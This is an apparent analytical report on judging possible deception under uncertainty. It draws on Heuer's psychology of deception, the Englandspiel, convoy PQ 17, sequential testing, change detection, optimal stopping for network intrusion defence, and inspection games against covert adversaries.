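*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) argues from psychology experiments that it is much easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to change his mind. People see what they expect, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous, as intelligence nearly always is. They also quickly form impressions that they are slow to give up. A deceiver who works with the target's expectations can therefore count on him to explain away whatever doesn't fit.

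This problem is worse when evidence arrives gradually. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, American analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's, and no single report was enough to change their view. In the convoy example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of manipulation only from 2% to 3%, and a busy commander would reasonably ignore it. But five independent reports like it would raise it to 13%, above the threshold, and ten would raise it to 54%. A commander who dismisses each report and starts again from 2% will never reach the threshold, however many such reports arrive.

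People also keep beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and the experimenters gave them invented feedback on how well they did. Even after the experimenters admitted inventing it, the participants went on believing that they were good or bad at the task. An officer who learns that an agent is under enemy control may likewise keep beliefs formed from the agent's reports. So it matters that Blum and Paté-Cornell's analyst goes back and recalculates.

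During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, no matter how blatantly he behaved.

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes two kinds of deception. One confuses the target by keeping several possibilities open, so that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. The other misleads him by making one wrong possibility look certain. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany presented its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin already expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the deception built on that expectation.

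A deception meant to confuse produces conflicting reports, which at least gives the commander a reason to investigate, whereas one meant to mislead produces reports that agree. People are more confident in a little consistent evidence than in a larger amount that contains contradictions, so the enemy gains by controlling every channel the commander consults. Agreement among those channels is reassuring only to the extent that the enemy could not have controlled them all.

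Heuer doubts that being on guard against deception helps a commander judge the evidence better. A general warning about deception makes people more sceptical of all the evidence, so their existing beliefs play a larger part in what they conclude. If the deceiver is exploiting those beliefs, the target will probably throw out the true reports, because they look wrong. A commander who is sure that the road is safe, and who hears that the enemy plants false reports, may decide that a scout's true report of armed men in the hills is one of them.

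Heuer's conclusion depends on how the commander uses the warning. The scout-post calculation discounts an all-clear because an enemy in ambush would want to send it. It does this whether or not the all-clear surprises the commander, so this kind of alertness does not favour existing beliefs. But people don't do such sums by instinct, and the biases Heuer describes persist even in people who know of them and try to correct for them. He concedes that it is hard to show that these biases were the main cause of any particular historical misjudgement, so his case that they matter in war is weaker than his case that they exist.

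### When everything looks like deception

Deception is an attractive explanation for a confusing situation because it replaces accidents and muddle with a plan. It also flatters the person who suspects it, since detecting deception passes for sophisticated analysis. Once someone has assumed deception, they can make almost any evidence fit by trusting the sources that confirm it and dismissing the others as compromised by the enemy. Heuer calls the hypothesis "almost immune to disconfirmation" and blames this for the CIA's difficulties in judging Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announcement of a visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but he came to make peace.

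A commander can check this reasoning with probability theory. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of all the reports a channel could send must add up to 100%. If the scout post has a 50% chance of having been captured, it sends an all-clear 55% of the time and an alarm 45% of the time when the plan is manipulated, compared with 95% and 5% when the plan is sound. The alarm is therefore evidence of manipulation, and the all-clear has to be evidence against it, even if weak. No consistent set of figures can make both reports evidence of an ambush.

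An officer who says the all-clear proves nothing, because the enemy surely controls the post, must also accept that an alarm from the post would show that the plan was sound, since the enemy would have suppressed a genuine alarm. This position, the last row of the earlier table, is consistent, but few people who dismiss an all-clear in this way would accept that consequence.

A commander can test a suspicion of deception by writing down, before the next report arrives, how probable each possible report is if the plan is manipulated and if it is sound. If the commander can't name a possible report that would lower the suspicion, new reports from that channel can't justify it either. This test puts numbers on Heuer's advice to judge each piece of evidence by how well it separates the rival hypotheses, since evidence that fits the favoured hypothesis may fit the others equally well. He also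 recommends asking what the enemy's plan would make visible, how likely anyone would be to see it, and what to infer if nobody has.

If the contrary evidence has already arrived, the commander can still estimate how likely the enemy is to have shaped it. Each additional channel the enemy must have captured is a further assumption with its own probability. This is why three all-clears from separate posts brought the probability down to 7%, even though each post was suspect.

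### Why historical rates of deception are not a prior

A commander who wants a better prior than a guess might look to Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, which provides the best-known historical figures. As Heuer reports them, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was attempted, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning was available in every case, but the victims were still deceived or surprised.

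The 91% is the probability that a deception works once someone tries it, and it doesn't measure how often anyone tries. The commander also can't get the prior by counting how many of Whaley's cases involved deception, because he collected only cases of surprise or deception. A larger collection, such as his later data on 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973, helps only if it includes uneventful operations in their true proportion.

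Random sampling gives a much lower estimate of how common deception is. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, where earlier estimates had been above 80%. A convoy commander who used 80% as the prior would never send a truck, since an unflagged convoy would still have a 30% chance of being manipulated. Even Skeffington's range is much too high a prior for a convoy. Both sides have strong reasons to deceive in a battle, and most nightly supply runs are not battles. The range also covers deception anywhere in an operation, which is a much broader category than manipulation of one particular plan.

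Whaley's data are more useful on how well people recognise deception. He found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients accepted all five sets of plans that were fabricated and rejected four of the five that were genuine. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries. Ten cases from a historian's collection can't establish a rate, but Heuer explains the pattern well. Deceivers write plans that their target will find believable, while a genuine plan for a surprise attack is bound to look odd to the side it is meant to surprise.

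### The Englandspiel

In the Englandspiel, or "England game", German intelligence used captured radio operators from the spring of 1942 to deceive the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. SOE was parachuting agents into the Netherlands and arranging their reception by radio. The equivalent of halting an automated plan would have been to stop the drops.

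SOE gave each radio operator a security check, an agreed peculiarity such as a deliberate mistake, to include in his messages while he was free and to leave out or falsify if the Germans captured him. Hubert Lauwers, an operator who had parachuted in during November 1941, was captured early the next March after an informer betrayed him. His captors made him transmit, and he was confident that London would notice his false check, according to The Independent. Instead, London told him to receive another agent, code-named Watercress, who landed on 27 March and was immediately captured. More agents followed. When messages kept arriving without proper checks, London even reminded one operator to use his.

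The officers in London had some excuse at first, because messages arrived garbled and tired operators made coding mistakes, so a missing check did not prove capture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a captured operator always omits his check, that one free operator in 20 has permanently forgotten his, and that the others omit it from one message in ten. A single omission then has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of capture. Each further omission adds less, and the ratio for the whole series cannot exceed 20, because a free operator who has forgotten his check would produce the same series.

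That should still have been enough to stop the drops. If the prior probability that the Germans held an operator was 20%, which seems modest for an occupied country, one omission would raise it to 63%. At that level, stopping was right unless a needless stop would have wasted more than about 1.7 times what a justified stop would have saved. SOE's officers in effect gave the omission no weight.

As the Germans captured more operators and transmitted on their sets, London received reports that supported one another and seemed to come from independent sources. The Germans controlled all of them, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report.

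Doubts did arise inside SOE. Leo Marks, who was in charge of its agents' codes, noticed that messages from the Netherlands lacked the coding errors that agents under pressure normally made. This was new evidence, unlike another missing check, because forgetting a check would not make an operator's coding perfect. Marks also set a trap for one operator by ending a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did. The operator immediately sent the same letters back. The Royal Air Force, which was losing aircraft on the flights, was also worried.

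The retired economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would attribute the continued drops to "tunnel vision", where others have seen stupidity. He notes that other sections of SOE also failed to heed signs that the Germans were operating their radios. He also points out that SOE had an incentive to believe in the Dutch network, because until March 1943 it had few other successes apart from its secret armies in France and a sabotage operation in Norway. Officers who admitted that the Germans ran the network would have given up one of SOE's main achievements.

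SOE also had few outsiders to contradict it. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, SOE had bad relations with the Dutch intelligence service in London, and its Dutch section at first worked without the Dutch agencies' knowledge. An independent channel could have exposed the deception, but only if the two services had compared what they knew.

Some people in the Netherlands later suspected that Britain had deliberately sacrificed the agents as part of its own deception. The British government's secrecy encouraged this suspicion. UK Parliament's *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)* records a member of the House of Commons asking why the government had refused to let official witnesses give evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. But blunders and wishful thinking are enough to explain what happened, and the theory of a secret plan has the appeal Heuer warns about.

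The Independent puts the loss at 50 agents, many of whom died in the Mauthausen concentration camp. Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland, where they reported that the Germans controlled the network. The Germans used a captured radio to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo. When Dourlein and Ubbink reached England, the British locked them up in Brixton prison.

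## When waiting is worth its price

SOE's officers could have postponed a single drop while they tested the operator by independent means. Such a hold makes sense when the evidence it brings is worth the delay.

### What one more check is worth

After tonight's flag, halting would lose 10 and complying would lose an expected 27. The commander could instead keep the trucks at the depot for half an hour while a second, independent detector of equal accuracy checks the plan.

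There is a 28% chance that the second detector also raises a flag. The probability of manipulation then rises to 87%, and the commander halts and loses 10. In the other 72% of cases there is no second flag, the probability falls to about 4%, and the trucks leave with an expected loss of 3.7. The expected loss from holding is therefore

0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 3.7 ≈ 5.5,

plus the cost of the hold itself. Without the check, the best choice loses 10, so the check is worth up to about 4.5. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If half an hour's delay costs 1, the commander should hold. If it costs 6, perhaps because the garrison needs the supplies by midnight, halting at once is better. Even a check that never made a mistake would be worth only 7.3, because the commander would still have to halt the 27% of flagged convoys that really are in danger.

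All of this value comes from the chance that the answer will change what the commander does. The commander would halt after the first flag anyway, so a second flag changes nothing. Waiting helps only when there is no second flag, because the trucks can then leave.

A check that cannot change the commander's action isn't worth waiting for, however much it reveals. For the scout post with a 50% chance of having been captured, the probability of deception would be 18% after an all-clear and 77% after an alarm. Both are above the threshold, so waiting for the report only adds delay. The same is true of a second detector that shares the first one's sensor. Before ordering a hold, a commander can ask whether any possible result would change the decision.

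The value of the same check depends on how suspicious the commander already is.

| Probability of manipulation before the check | Best action without the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Comply | 0 |
| 2% | Comply | 1.1 |
| 10% | Either | 7.7 |
| 27% | Halt | 4.5 |
| 50% | Halt | 0.3 |
| 87% | Halt | 0 |

The check is worth most at the halting threshold, where the commander has no reason to prefer either action. When the chance of an ambush is 50%, the commander is much less sure whether there is one, but the check is worth less because the right action is already clear and even an all-clear would barely change it.

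### From one check to many

After one check, the commander can order another. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop checking. In his sequential test, the tester keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. For the convoy, each flag adds about 2.9 to the total and each check without a flag subtracts about 2.3. The tester accepts that the plan is manipulated if the total reaches an upper boundary, accepts that it is sound if the total reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise makes another observation.

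The prior and the running total together determine the probability of manipulation, so the boundaries can also be written as probabilities. If each check counts as a loss of 1 and further independent checks are always available, the convoy's boundaries are about 1.4% and 83%. After the first flag, the probability was 27%, so the commander should check again. A second flag would raise it to 87%, and the commander would halt.

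If the second check raises no flag, the probability is about 4%. That would be low enough to send the trucks if no more checks were possible, but another check adds only 1 to the loss, so checking again is better. If the next check raises no flag either, the probability falls to 0.4% and the trucks leave. If it does raise a flag, the probability rises to 41% and the checking continues. The expected loss, including what the checks add, is about 5.2, compared with 6.5 when only one check is allowed.

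The boundaries are far apart because the loss from a check is small compared with the loss from a mistake. They move closer together as the loss per check grows, and when it reaches about 7.7 they meet at the ordinary 10% threshold, where no check is worthwhile. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the plan is sound or manipulated. The proof assumes independent observations.

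### Watching for the moment of change

Wald's test assumes that the plan is either sound throughout the test or manipulated throughout it. But an enemy may need three weeks to learn the convoys' timetable, so the convoys are safe at first and in danger later. The commander then wants to know whether manipulation has begun, and usually has to let the convoys run while watching for it. The harm from waiting is whatever the enemy does between the start of the manipulation and its detection.

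Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a Bayesian version, in which the commander knows how likely manipulation is to begin each day. Each night, the commander raises the probability of manipulation to allow for the chance that it began that day, then updates it on the evidence. The commander sounds the alarm when the probability passes a threshold.

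Suppose the enemy has a 1% chance each night of starting to exploit the convoys and, once started, exploits every one. After many nights without a flag, the probability that the enemy has started settles at about 0.1%. It never reaches zero, because the enemy may have started tonight. One flag raises it to about 17%. A second flag the next night would then raise it to about 80%, while a night without one would lower it to about 2%. There is no lower boundary at which the commander can rule out exploitation for good, because reassuring evidence can't show that the enemy won't start tomorrow.

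The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that needs no prior, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Like Wald's test, it adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, but it resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log likelihood ratio).

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set level. Without the reset, thirty nights with no flag would leave the total at about −68, and it would take 24 flags in a row to bring it back above zero. An enemy who started ambushing convoys on the thirty-first night could continue for weeks before the new flags offset the earlier safe nights.

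Gary Lorden proposed a worst-case criterion for judging such methods without a prior. The commander first chooses γ, the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms. The best method is the one that meets this requirement with the smallest average detection delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading history. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion.

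Lorden also found how the smallest achievable delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the result as

delay ≈ log γ / D,

where the logarithm is natural and the approximation improves as γ grows. D is the information that each observation carries, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average amount that one observation adds to the running total once manipulation has begun. To keep false alarms as rare as one in γ observations, the alarm has to be set at a height of roughly log γ, and a total that climbs by D at each step takes log γ / D steps to get there.

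For example, a commander may be monitoring a sensor whose readings vary around a steady average, following the normal bell curve, and manipulation shifts the average by one standard deviation. D is then half the square of the shift, or 0.5. If the commander accepts one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 readings. (The formula is somewhat pessimistic for a γ this small. A finer approximation gives between ten and eleven.)

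Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings to this delay. Halving the shift cuts D to a quarter and lengthens the delay to about 55 readings. A commander can therefore reduce false alarms with a modest increase in delay, but no alarm setting makes up for a sensor that barely registers the enemy's actions. The convoy detector is very informative by comparison, with a D of about 2.4, so at one false alarm per 1,000 nights it would take about three nights to reveal an enemy who attacked every convoy. The law also holds only if the size of the change doesn't depend on the detector, and an enemy who knows γ can choose a change small enough that the law no longer applies.

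### When halts are limited

So far the commander could halt as often as the evidence justified. Now suppose the garrison has reserves for only one late delivery in the next 30 nights. The commander can then halt only once in that period, so has to compare halting tonight with saving the halt for a later night.

The detector flags 6.7% of convoys, so there is an 87% chance of at least one more flag in the remaining 29 nights. Halting a flagged convoy reduces the expected loss by about 17, from 27 to 10. Keeping the halt in reserve is therefore worth about 0.87 × 17, or 15. A halt tonight has to save at least that much, which raises the threshold for halting from 10% to about 25%. Tonight's flag, which puts suspicion at 27%, still narrowly justifies a halt, but a suspicion of 18%, such as the one left by the doubtful all-clear, is now too low.

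Optimal stopping is the mathematics of choosing when to act as information arrives. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) applies it to a defender who protects a computer network and can take a limited number of defensive actions, or stops, in a fixed order. The first revokes users' security certificates, which recovers any accounts the attacker has taken over. The second blocks traffic from suspicious addresses. The third blocks the gateway to the network, which shuts out both the attacker and every legitimate user.

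In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each 30-second period. The defender can't see it directly and observes only the numbers of severe alerts, lesser alerts and login attempts. The defender uses these counts to update the probability of an intrusion by Bayes' rule, then either takes the next stop or continues. The defender earns a reward of 1 for each period of normal service and a reward for taking a stop during an intrusion, but is penalized for letting an intrusion continue. A defender who uses up the stops before an intrusion begins loses service without any benefit.

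Hammar and Stadler prove that a defender with one stop should use it when the probability of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold. With several stops, the threshold depends on how many remain, and it stays the same or rises as they are used up. This second result assumes that higher alert counts always point more strongly towards an intrusion, which Hammar and Stadler judged reasonable from 21,000 periods of measurements. The result agrees with the garrison example, where having only one halt left made the commander more reluctant to use it.

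A test of the idea used a working copy of a network with 31 components and scripts for three attackers. The novice guesses passwords by brute force and scans noisily, and can be defeated with one stop. The experienced attacker scans more quietly and takes two stops to defeat. The expert avoids brute force altogether and takes three. A learning program found thresholds for each attacker from 10,000 simulated episodes.

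The learned thresholds prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom led the defender to stop before one had started. They did much better than a rule of stopping at any alert, and better than Snort, an intrusion-detection program, set to block traffic automatically. They did less well against the two quieter attackers, who triggered alerts much like those from ordinary traffic, and the defender stopped too early more often.

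The learned thresholds also outperformed Shiryaev's method with a single threshold of 75%. Hammar and Stadler credit the extra thresholds, though this can explain the advantage only against the two attackers who take more than one stop to defeat. The test also favoured the defender. Each attacker followed a fixed script, and the program learned a separate set of thresholds for each one, so the defender in effect knew in advance which attacker it would face. Each evaluation on the working copy, rather than in the simulation, covered only five episodes. The results are good evidence that thresholds work against an enemy with known habits.

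### When time runs out

A commander can wait only as long as a halt could still be carried out before the point of no return. As that deadline approaches, less time remains for further checks, and the two boundaries of Wald's test converge on the ordinary halting threshold. Earlier in the evening, a convoy commander who puts the probability of deception at 5% and one who puts it at 15% should both order another check. At the deadline, the first should comply and the second should halt.

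Waiting is more dangerous if the commander doesn't know when it will be too late to halt the plan. Suppose the second detector will report while the trucks are driving, and a recall is useless once they enter a gorge. If the report arrives in time, the expected loss is 5.5, as before. If it arrives too late, the loss is 27. Waiting is better than recalling the trucks at once only if the report has at least a 79% chance of arriving in time. A commander who knew exactly when the trucks would reach the gorge could avoid this risk by waiting until just before then and recalling them if no report had come.

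Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the deadline as another unknown to estimate. For each future period, their warning model gives the probability that the crisis first reaches its end point in that period.

Airline crews set a deadline for abandoning each take-off before it begins. They calculate a decision speed, V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely. At low speed, crews will usually stop for almost any warning, since a needless stop causes only a short delay. Closer to V1, they stop only for serious problems such as a fire or an engine failure, because hard braking at high speed is dangerous. After V1, they continue the take-off even if an engine fails.

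In the formula, H rises with speed and D − R, the amount that a stop saves, falls. Past V1, D − R is normally negative, so the pilot should continue even if certain that an engine has failed. The main exception is an aircraft that can't fly, because running off the end of the runway would do less harm than trying to take off.

Nuclear warning reverses the usual position, because the intervention is the irreversible act. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, her 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Barbara Marsh calculated how many minutes an American president would lose by waiting for a second check. Under a launch-on-warning policy, the president could order a retaliatory strike after one type of sensor had indicated an attack. With launch under attack, he would first wait for a second type to confirm it, such as radar after an infrared satellite.

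Marsh estimated that the second detection would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after an enemy launch. Carrying out the president's order would take at least three minutes, so he would have to give it no later than three minutes before impact.

| Second detection after | Time left to decide, land-based missile (30-minute flight) | Time left to decide, submarine missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
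| 5.5 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 9.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | None |

Waiting for the slower confirmation used up only three of the president's 20.5 minutes if the missile was land-based, but it could use up all the available time if the missile came from a submarine. Marsh thought that, with shock and confusion, carrying out the order would more realistically take six minutes, which would leave the president even less time.

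She then estimated how much the second check reduced the risk of accidental war. American warning centres had called six high-level conferences over false alarms, which she averaged to one a year. A president who launched on every such alarm would start an accidental war after about a year. The wait could be longer, because an alarm would have to last long enough to convince him. An accidental launch under attack would require two false alarms from different sensors within 27 minutes of each other. At one alarm a year, the chance of a second one following that closely is about 1 in 19,467, so the expected wait for an accidental war is at least 19,467 years.

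The second figure is much less reliable than the first because it assumes that false alarms in the two systems are independent. Marsh acknowledges that sabotage would raise the probability. If only one false alarm in a hundred came from a cause that affected both types of sensor, such as a shared fault or an intruder, the expected wait would fall to about 100 years. The second check would still be well worth three minutes, but it would make an accident about 100 times rarer instead of 19,000 times rarer.

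### Convoy PQ 17

On the evening of 4 July 1942, the British Admiralty ordered an Arctic convoy to scatter because it believed the German battleship Tirpitz was about to attack. It was still expecting more information when it gave the order, and nobody could regroup the ships once they had separated.

Convoy PQ 17 had left Iceland on 27 June with 36 merchant ships, bound for northern Russia. According to Vego (2016), its cargo included 594 tanks and 297 aircraft. The ships sailed close together so that the escorts and their own guns could protect them against aircraft and submarines. But a battleship could outrange those guns and sink the ships one after another. If one attacked, scattering would give some of them a chance to escape.

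Admiral Sir John Tovey, who commanded Britain's Home Fleet, had suggested a reversible measure. According to his official despatch (The London Gazette, 1950), he proposed that the convoy turn back for twelve or eighteen hours at a set point, unless information showed that the German ships had not put to sea. He mainly wanted to lure the ships farther west or keep them longer among Allied submarines, but the delay would also have allowed time for news to arrive. The Admiralty rejected the proposal, although its own instructions allowed it to turn the convoy back temporarily.

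By the afternoon of 4 July, the British knew that Tirpitz had left her base at Trondheim. Bad weather had kept aircraft from searching the Norwegian ports, and nobody had found her since. Codebreakers were "tolerably certain" that two other large warships had reached Altafjord, in the far north of Norway and within range of the convoy. At about 6.39 p.m., Rear Admiral Louis Hamilton, who commanded the cruisers covering the convoy, received a signal that more information might be available shortly and that he should stay with the merchant ships. At about 8.20, some 23 torpedo bombers attacked. They hit three ships, two of which had to be sunk, and four of the bombers were lost. The convoy stayed in formation.

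The First Sea Lord, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, decided not to wait longer. The Admiralty ordered the cruisers to withdraw westward and the merchant ships to disperse, then changed "disperse" to "scatter". The change only corrected the wording, but it suggested to the captains that the enemy was almost upon them. The convoy scattered at 10.15 p.m., about three and a half hours after the signal that promised more information. In Milton's popular account, only one of Pound's staff officers supported the decision, and the others wanted to keep the convoy together or at least wait until they knew more.

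Tirpitz was in Altafjord. Vego reports that at 5.45 that afternoon the German ships there were at three hours' notice to sail and could not attack without Hitler's approval. They put to sea the next day, after the convoy had scattered, and turned back that evening without reaching it.

After the convoy scattered, German aircraft and submarines sank 21 of its 34 remaining ships, including an oiler and a rescue ship, according to Tovey's despatch in The London Gazette. Three ships had been lost earlier, bringing the total to 24, the figure also given in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Convoy is to Scatter*.

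The British misjudged this threat, but the Germans had not faked it. The German plan depended on moving the ships north in secret, and German commanders wrongly believed that they had done so. They were not trying to frighten the convoy into scattering. It was the British who used deception in the operation, sailing a dummy convoy towards Norway to draw attention away from PQ 17, but German aircraft never noticed it.

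A rough calculation shows how sure Pound needed to be that Tirpitz was coming before he scattered PQ 17. The previous convoy, PQ 16, had stayed together and lost eight ships. If PQ 17 had also lost eight, five ships would have sunk after that evening instead of 21, so scattering when Tirpitz was not coming lost about 16 ships unnecessarily. Suppose that Tirpitz would have sunk all 34 ships if it had found them in formation, and that scattering would still have held the loss to 21. Scattering would then have saved 13 ships. The halting threshold is therefore 16/(16 + 13), or about 55%. The assumptions about Tirpitz favour scattering, which lowers this figure. However, Pound couldn't know how many scattered ships would be lost, and if he expected far fewer than 21, his threshold would have been lower still.

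Pound also had a real deadline. The convoy was steering to put 400 miles between itself and the German airfield at Banak, near Altafjord. At 30 knots, a battleship would cover that distance in about 13 hours. If Tirpitz had sailed at midday, she could have arrived soon after one in the morning. In that case Pound could not have waited much longer, because the merchant ships needed several hours to spread out before she arrived. But he had no report that she had sailed. By acting when he did, he gave up the chance to use a report placing her in harbour, which would have removed the reason to scatter.

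Leo Gradwell, a barrister who commanded the armed trawler Ayrshire, partly undid the order by keeping three merchant ships with him and taking them into the ice, where they stayed from 5 to 7 July. Sebag-Montefiore writes in *A Maritime Epic* that without Gradwell four more ships might well have been sunk.

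## An adversary who stays below the threshold

So far this report has treated the 2% prior as a fixed fact about the road. But the enemy decides how often to manipulate plans, and he may do so by watching how often the commander halts. The commander's rule for halting then changes the prior it depends on. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

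### The inspection game

In the simplest version, the commander has no detector. Before each convoy, the enemy decides whether to manipulate the plan, and the commander, without seeing this choice, decides whether to halt or comply. Game theorists call this an inspection game, because a tax office faces the same problem when it decides whom to audit.

The commander's losses are the usual ones. Suppose the enemy gains 30 if a manipulated plan runs and loses 70 if the commander halts it, perhaps because troops then find the ambush party. The enemy gains and loses nothing if he doesn't manipulate the plan.

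| | Enemy refrains | Enemy manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Commander loses 0, enemy gains 0 | Commander loses 100, enemy gains 30 |
| Halt | Commander loses 10, enemy gains 0 | Commander loses 10, enemy loses 70 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the commander always complies, the enemy manipulates every plan, so the commander should halt. But once the commander always halts, the enemy stops manipulating plans, and the commander should comply again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

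The enemy is willing to choose at random only if manipulating and refraining give him the same average result. If q is the probability of a halt, this requires

30(1 − q) − 70q = 0,

so the commander halts 30% of convoys. The commander, likewise, must expect the same loss from halting as from complying. If m is the probability of manipulation, then

mD = (1 − m)H + mR, and therefore m = H / (H + D − R).

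The halting threshold for the convoy is a 10% chance of manipulation. The enemy manipulates exactly that often because the commander would halt every convoy if the enemy did it more, and none if the enemy did it less.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's gains and losses. If the commander's loss from a miss doubles to 200, he still halts 30% of convoys, because the enemy's gains and losses haven't changed, but manipulation falls by half, to 5%. If the enemy loses 140 when caught instead of 70, he manipulates as often as before, but the commander needs to halt only about 18% of convoys.

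In equilibrium, the commander's expected loss is 10 per convoy, no better than if he halted all of them. The equilibrium is also inconsistent with the 2% prior. At 2%, a commander without a detector would always comply, and an enemy who noticed would manipulate more plans. A 2% prior is plausible if the enemy has only enough men to ambush one convoy in fifty. He then mounts every ambush he can, and the commander is right to let unflagged convoys run.

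These results assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, that neither sees the other's choice in advance, and that both care only about their average result. They also assume that the enemy wants the convoy to run, so they don't cover an enemy who benefits from the halt itself.

### What a detector adds to the game

Suppose the commander has the detector again and the enemy's men are no longer limited. If the commander halted on every flag, each attempt would lose the enemy an average of 60, and the enemy would stop trying. Every flag would then be a false alarm, and the commander would be tempted to ignore them.

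In equilibrium, the commander halts on one flag in three, which still stops 30% of manipulated plans. The enemy manipulates about 0.6% of plans, the rate at which a flag raises the probability of manipulation to exactly 10%. The commander's expected loss falls from 10 per convoy to about 0.6. Most of this improvement comes from deterring manipulation, so a detector can be very valuable even if it seldom catches a manipulated plan.

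The enemy therefore has good reason to study the detector. If he can find a form of manipulation that the detector flags less than 30% of the time, he gains on average even when the commander halts on every flag.

### Hiding a small change in the noise

An enemy can avoid flags by manipulating less at a time. Suppose the depot that supplies the convoys counts its fuel every day, and the count is normally about 100 litres above or below the expected figure. An enemy who steals 100 litres a day shifts the average by one standard deviation. The CUSUM alarm from the previous section, which adds up evidence from one day to the next, would detect the theft fairly soon. If he steals 10 litres a day, the shift is only 0.1 standard deviations.

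The classical law for the detection delay, log γ / D, assumes that the size of the shift stays fixed as the commander requires a longer average time γ between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) drops that assumption. Its adversary knows γ and chooses the size of the shift based on it.

A small shift helps the adversary because, by a rough estimate, it takes many readings to stand out from chance. Over n readings, a shift of μ standard deviations in each moves the total by nμ, while chance moves it by about √n. The shift begins to stand out when nμ exceeds √n, which takes about 1/μ² readings. If the adversary sets μ near 1/√γ, this takes about γ readings, and by then the alarm would probably have gone off by chance.

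For a signal that the commander watches continuously, exact formulas exist. If h is the level at which the running total sets off the alarm, then

γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

The commander chooses h to satisfy the first equation, and the second then gives the average detection delay. For a shift of 0.1 and a γ of 1,000, h is about 2.09 and the delay is about 243 readings. The classical law gives 6.9/0.005, or about 1,380 readings, which can't be right because the alarm goes off after 1,000 readings on average even if nobody is stealing. The law is an approximation for large γ, and 1,000 is far too small at this shift.

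The correct delay of 243 days is shorter than the classical one, but it grows much faster if the adversary adapts. Suppose the commander allows only one false alarm in 10,000 readings. If the thief keeps taking 10 litres a day, the delay rises to about 605 days. If he cuts the theft to about 3.2 litres, it rises to about 2,430 days, ten times the original delay. Ramtin and colleagues prove that whenever the shift shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ. They call such an adversary covert. If the shift shrinks faster than that, the delay approaches γ itself, and the alarm comes barely sooner than it would by chance.

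But an adversary gains almost nothing by taking so little. Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage as the shift multiplied by the delay, which for the depot is the total fuel stolen before the alarm. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 days, their formulas give these results.

| Stolen per day (litres) | Average days until the alarm | Total stolen (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,050 |
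| 50 | 31 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 243 | 2,430 |
| 3 | 578 | 1,730 |
| 1 | 819 | 820 |

Damage is greatest when the shift is about 3.3/√γ, which here is slightly more than 10 litres a day. The maximum damage grows in proportion to √γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer lets the thief take about 3.2 times as much fuel. Against an enemy who always shifted the average by one standard deviation, the same change delayed the alarm by fewer than five readings. A commander who expects the enemy to adapt should therefore accept more false alarms than the classical law suggests.

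A more precise count also helps. If the daily variation fell from 100 litres to 50, the most the thief could take would fall by half. To get the same reduction by changing the alarm setting, the commander would have to accept four times as many false alarms.

Keeping γ secret helps much less. A thief who thinks γ is 100 or 10,000 when it is really 1,000 chooses the wrong amount to steal, but still gets away with about three-quarters of the maximum.

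These formulas favor the commander by assuming an alarm tuned to the exact size of the theft, which he wouldn't have in practice. They also restrict the adversary, who has to choose one constant shift and can't see the running total. A thief who could see it might steal heavily while the total was near zero and stop whenever it approached the alarm level.

Real sensors usually give separate readings, so the running total can jump past the alarm level instead of just reaching it, and exact formulas are no longer available. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) show that these jumps become negligible as the change gets smaller, at least for readings with a normal or exponential distribution, and that the same scaling holds. An adversary can also hide by making the readings slightly more variable without changing their average.

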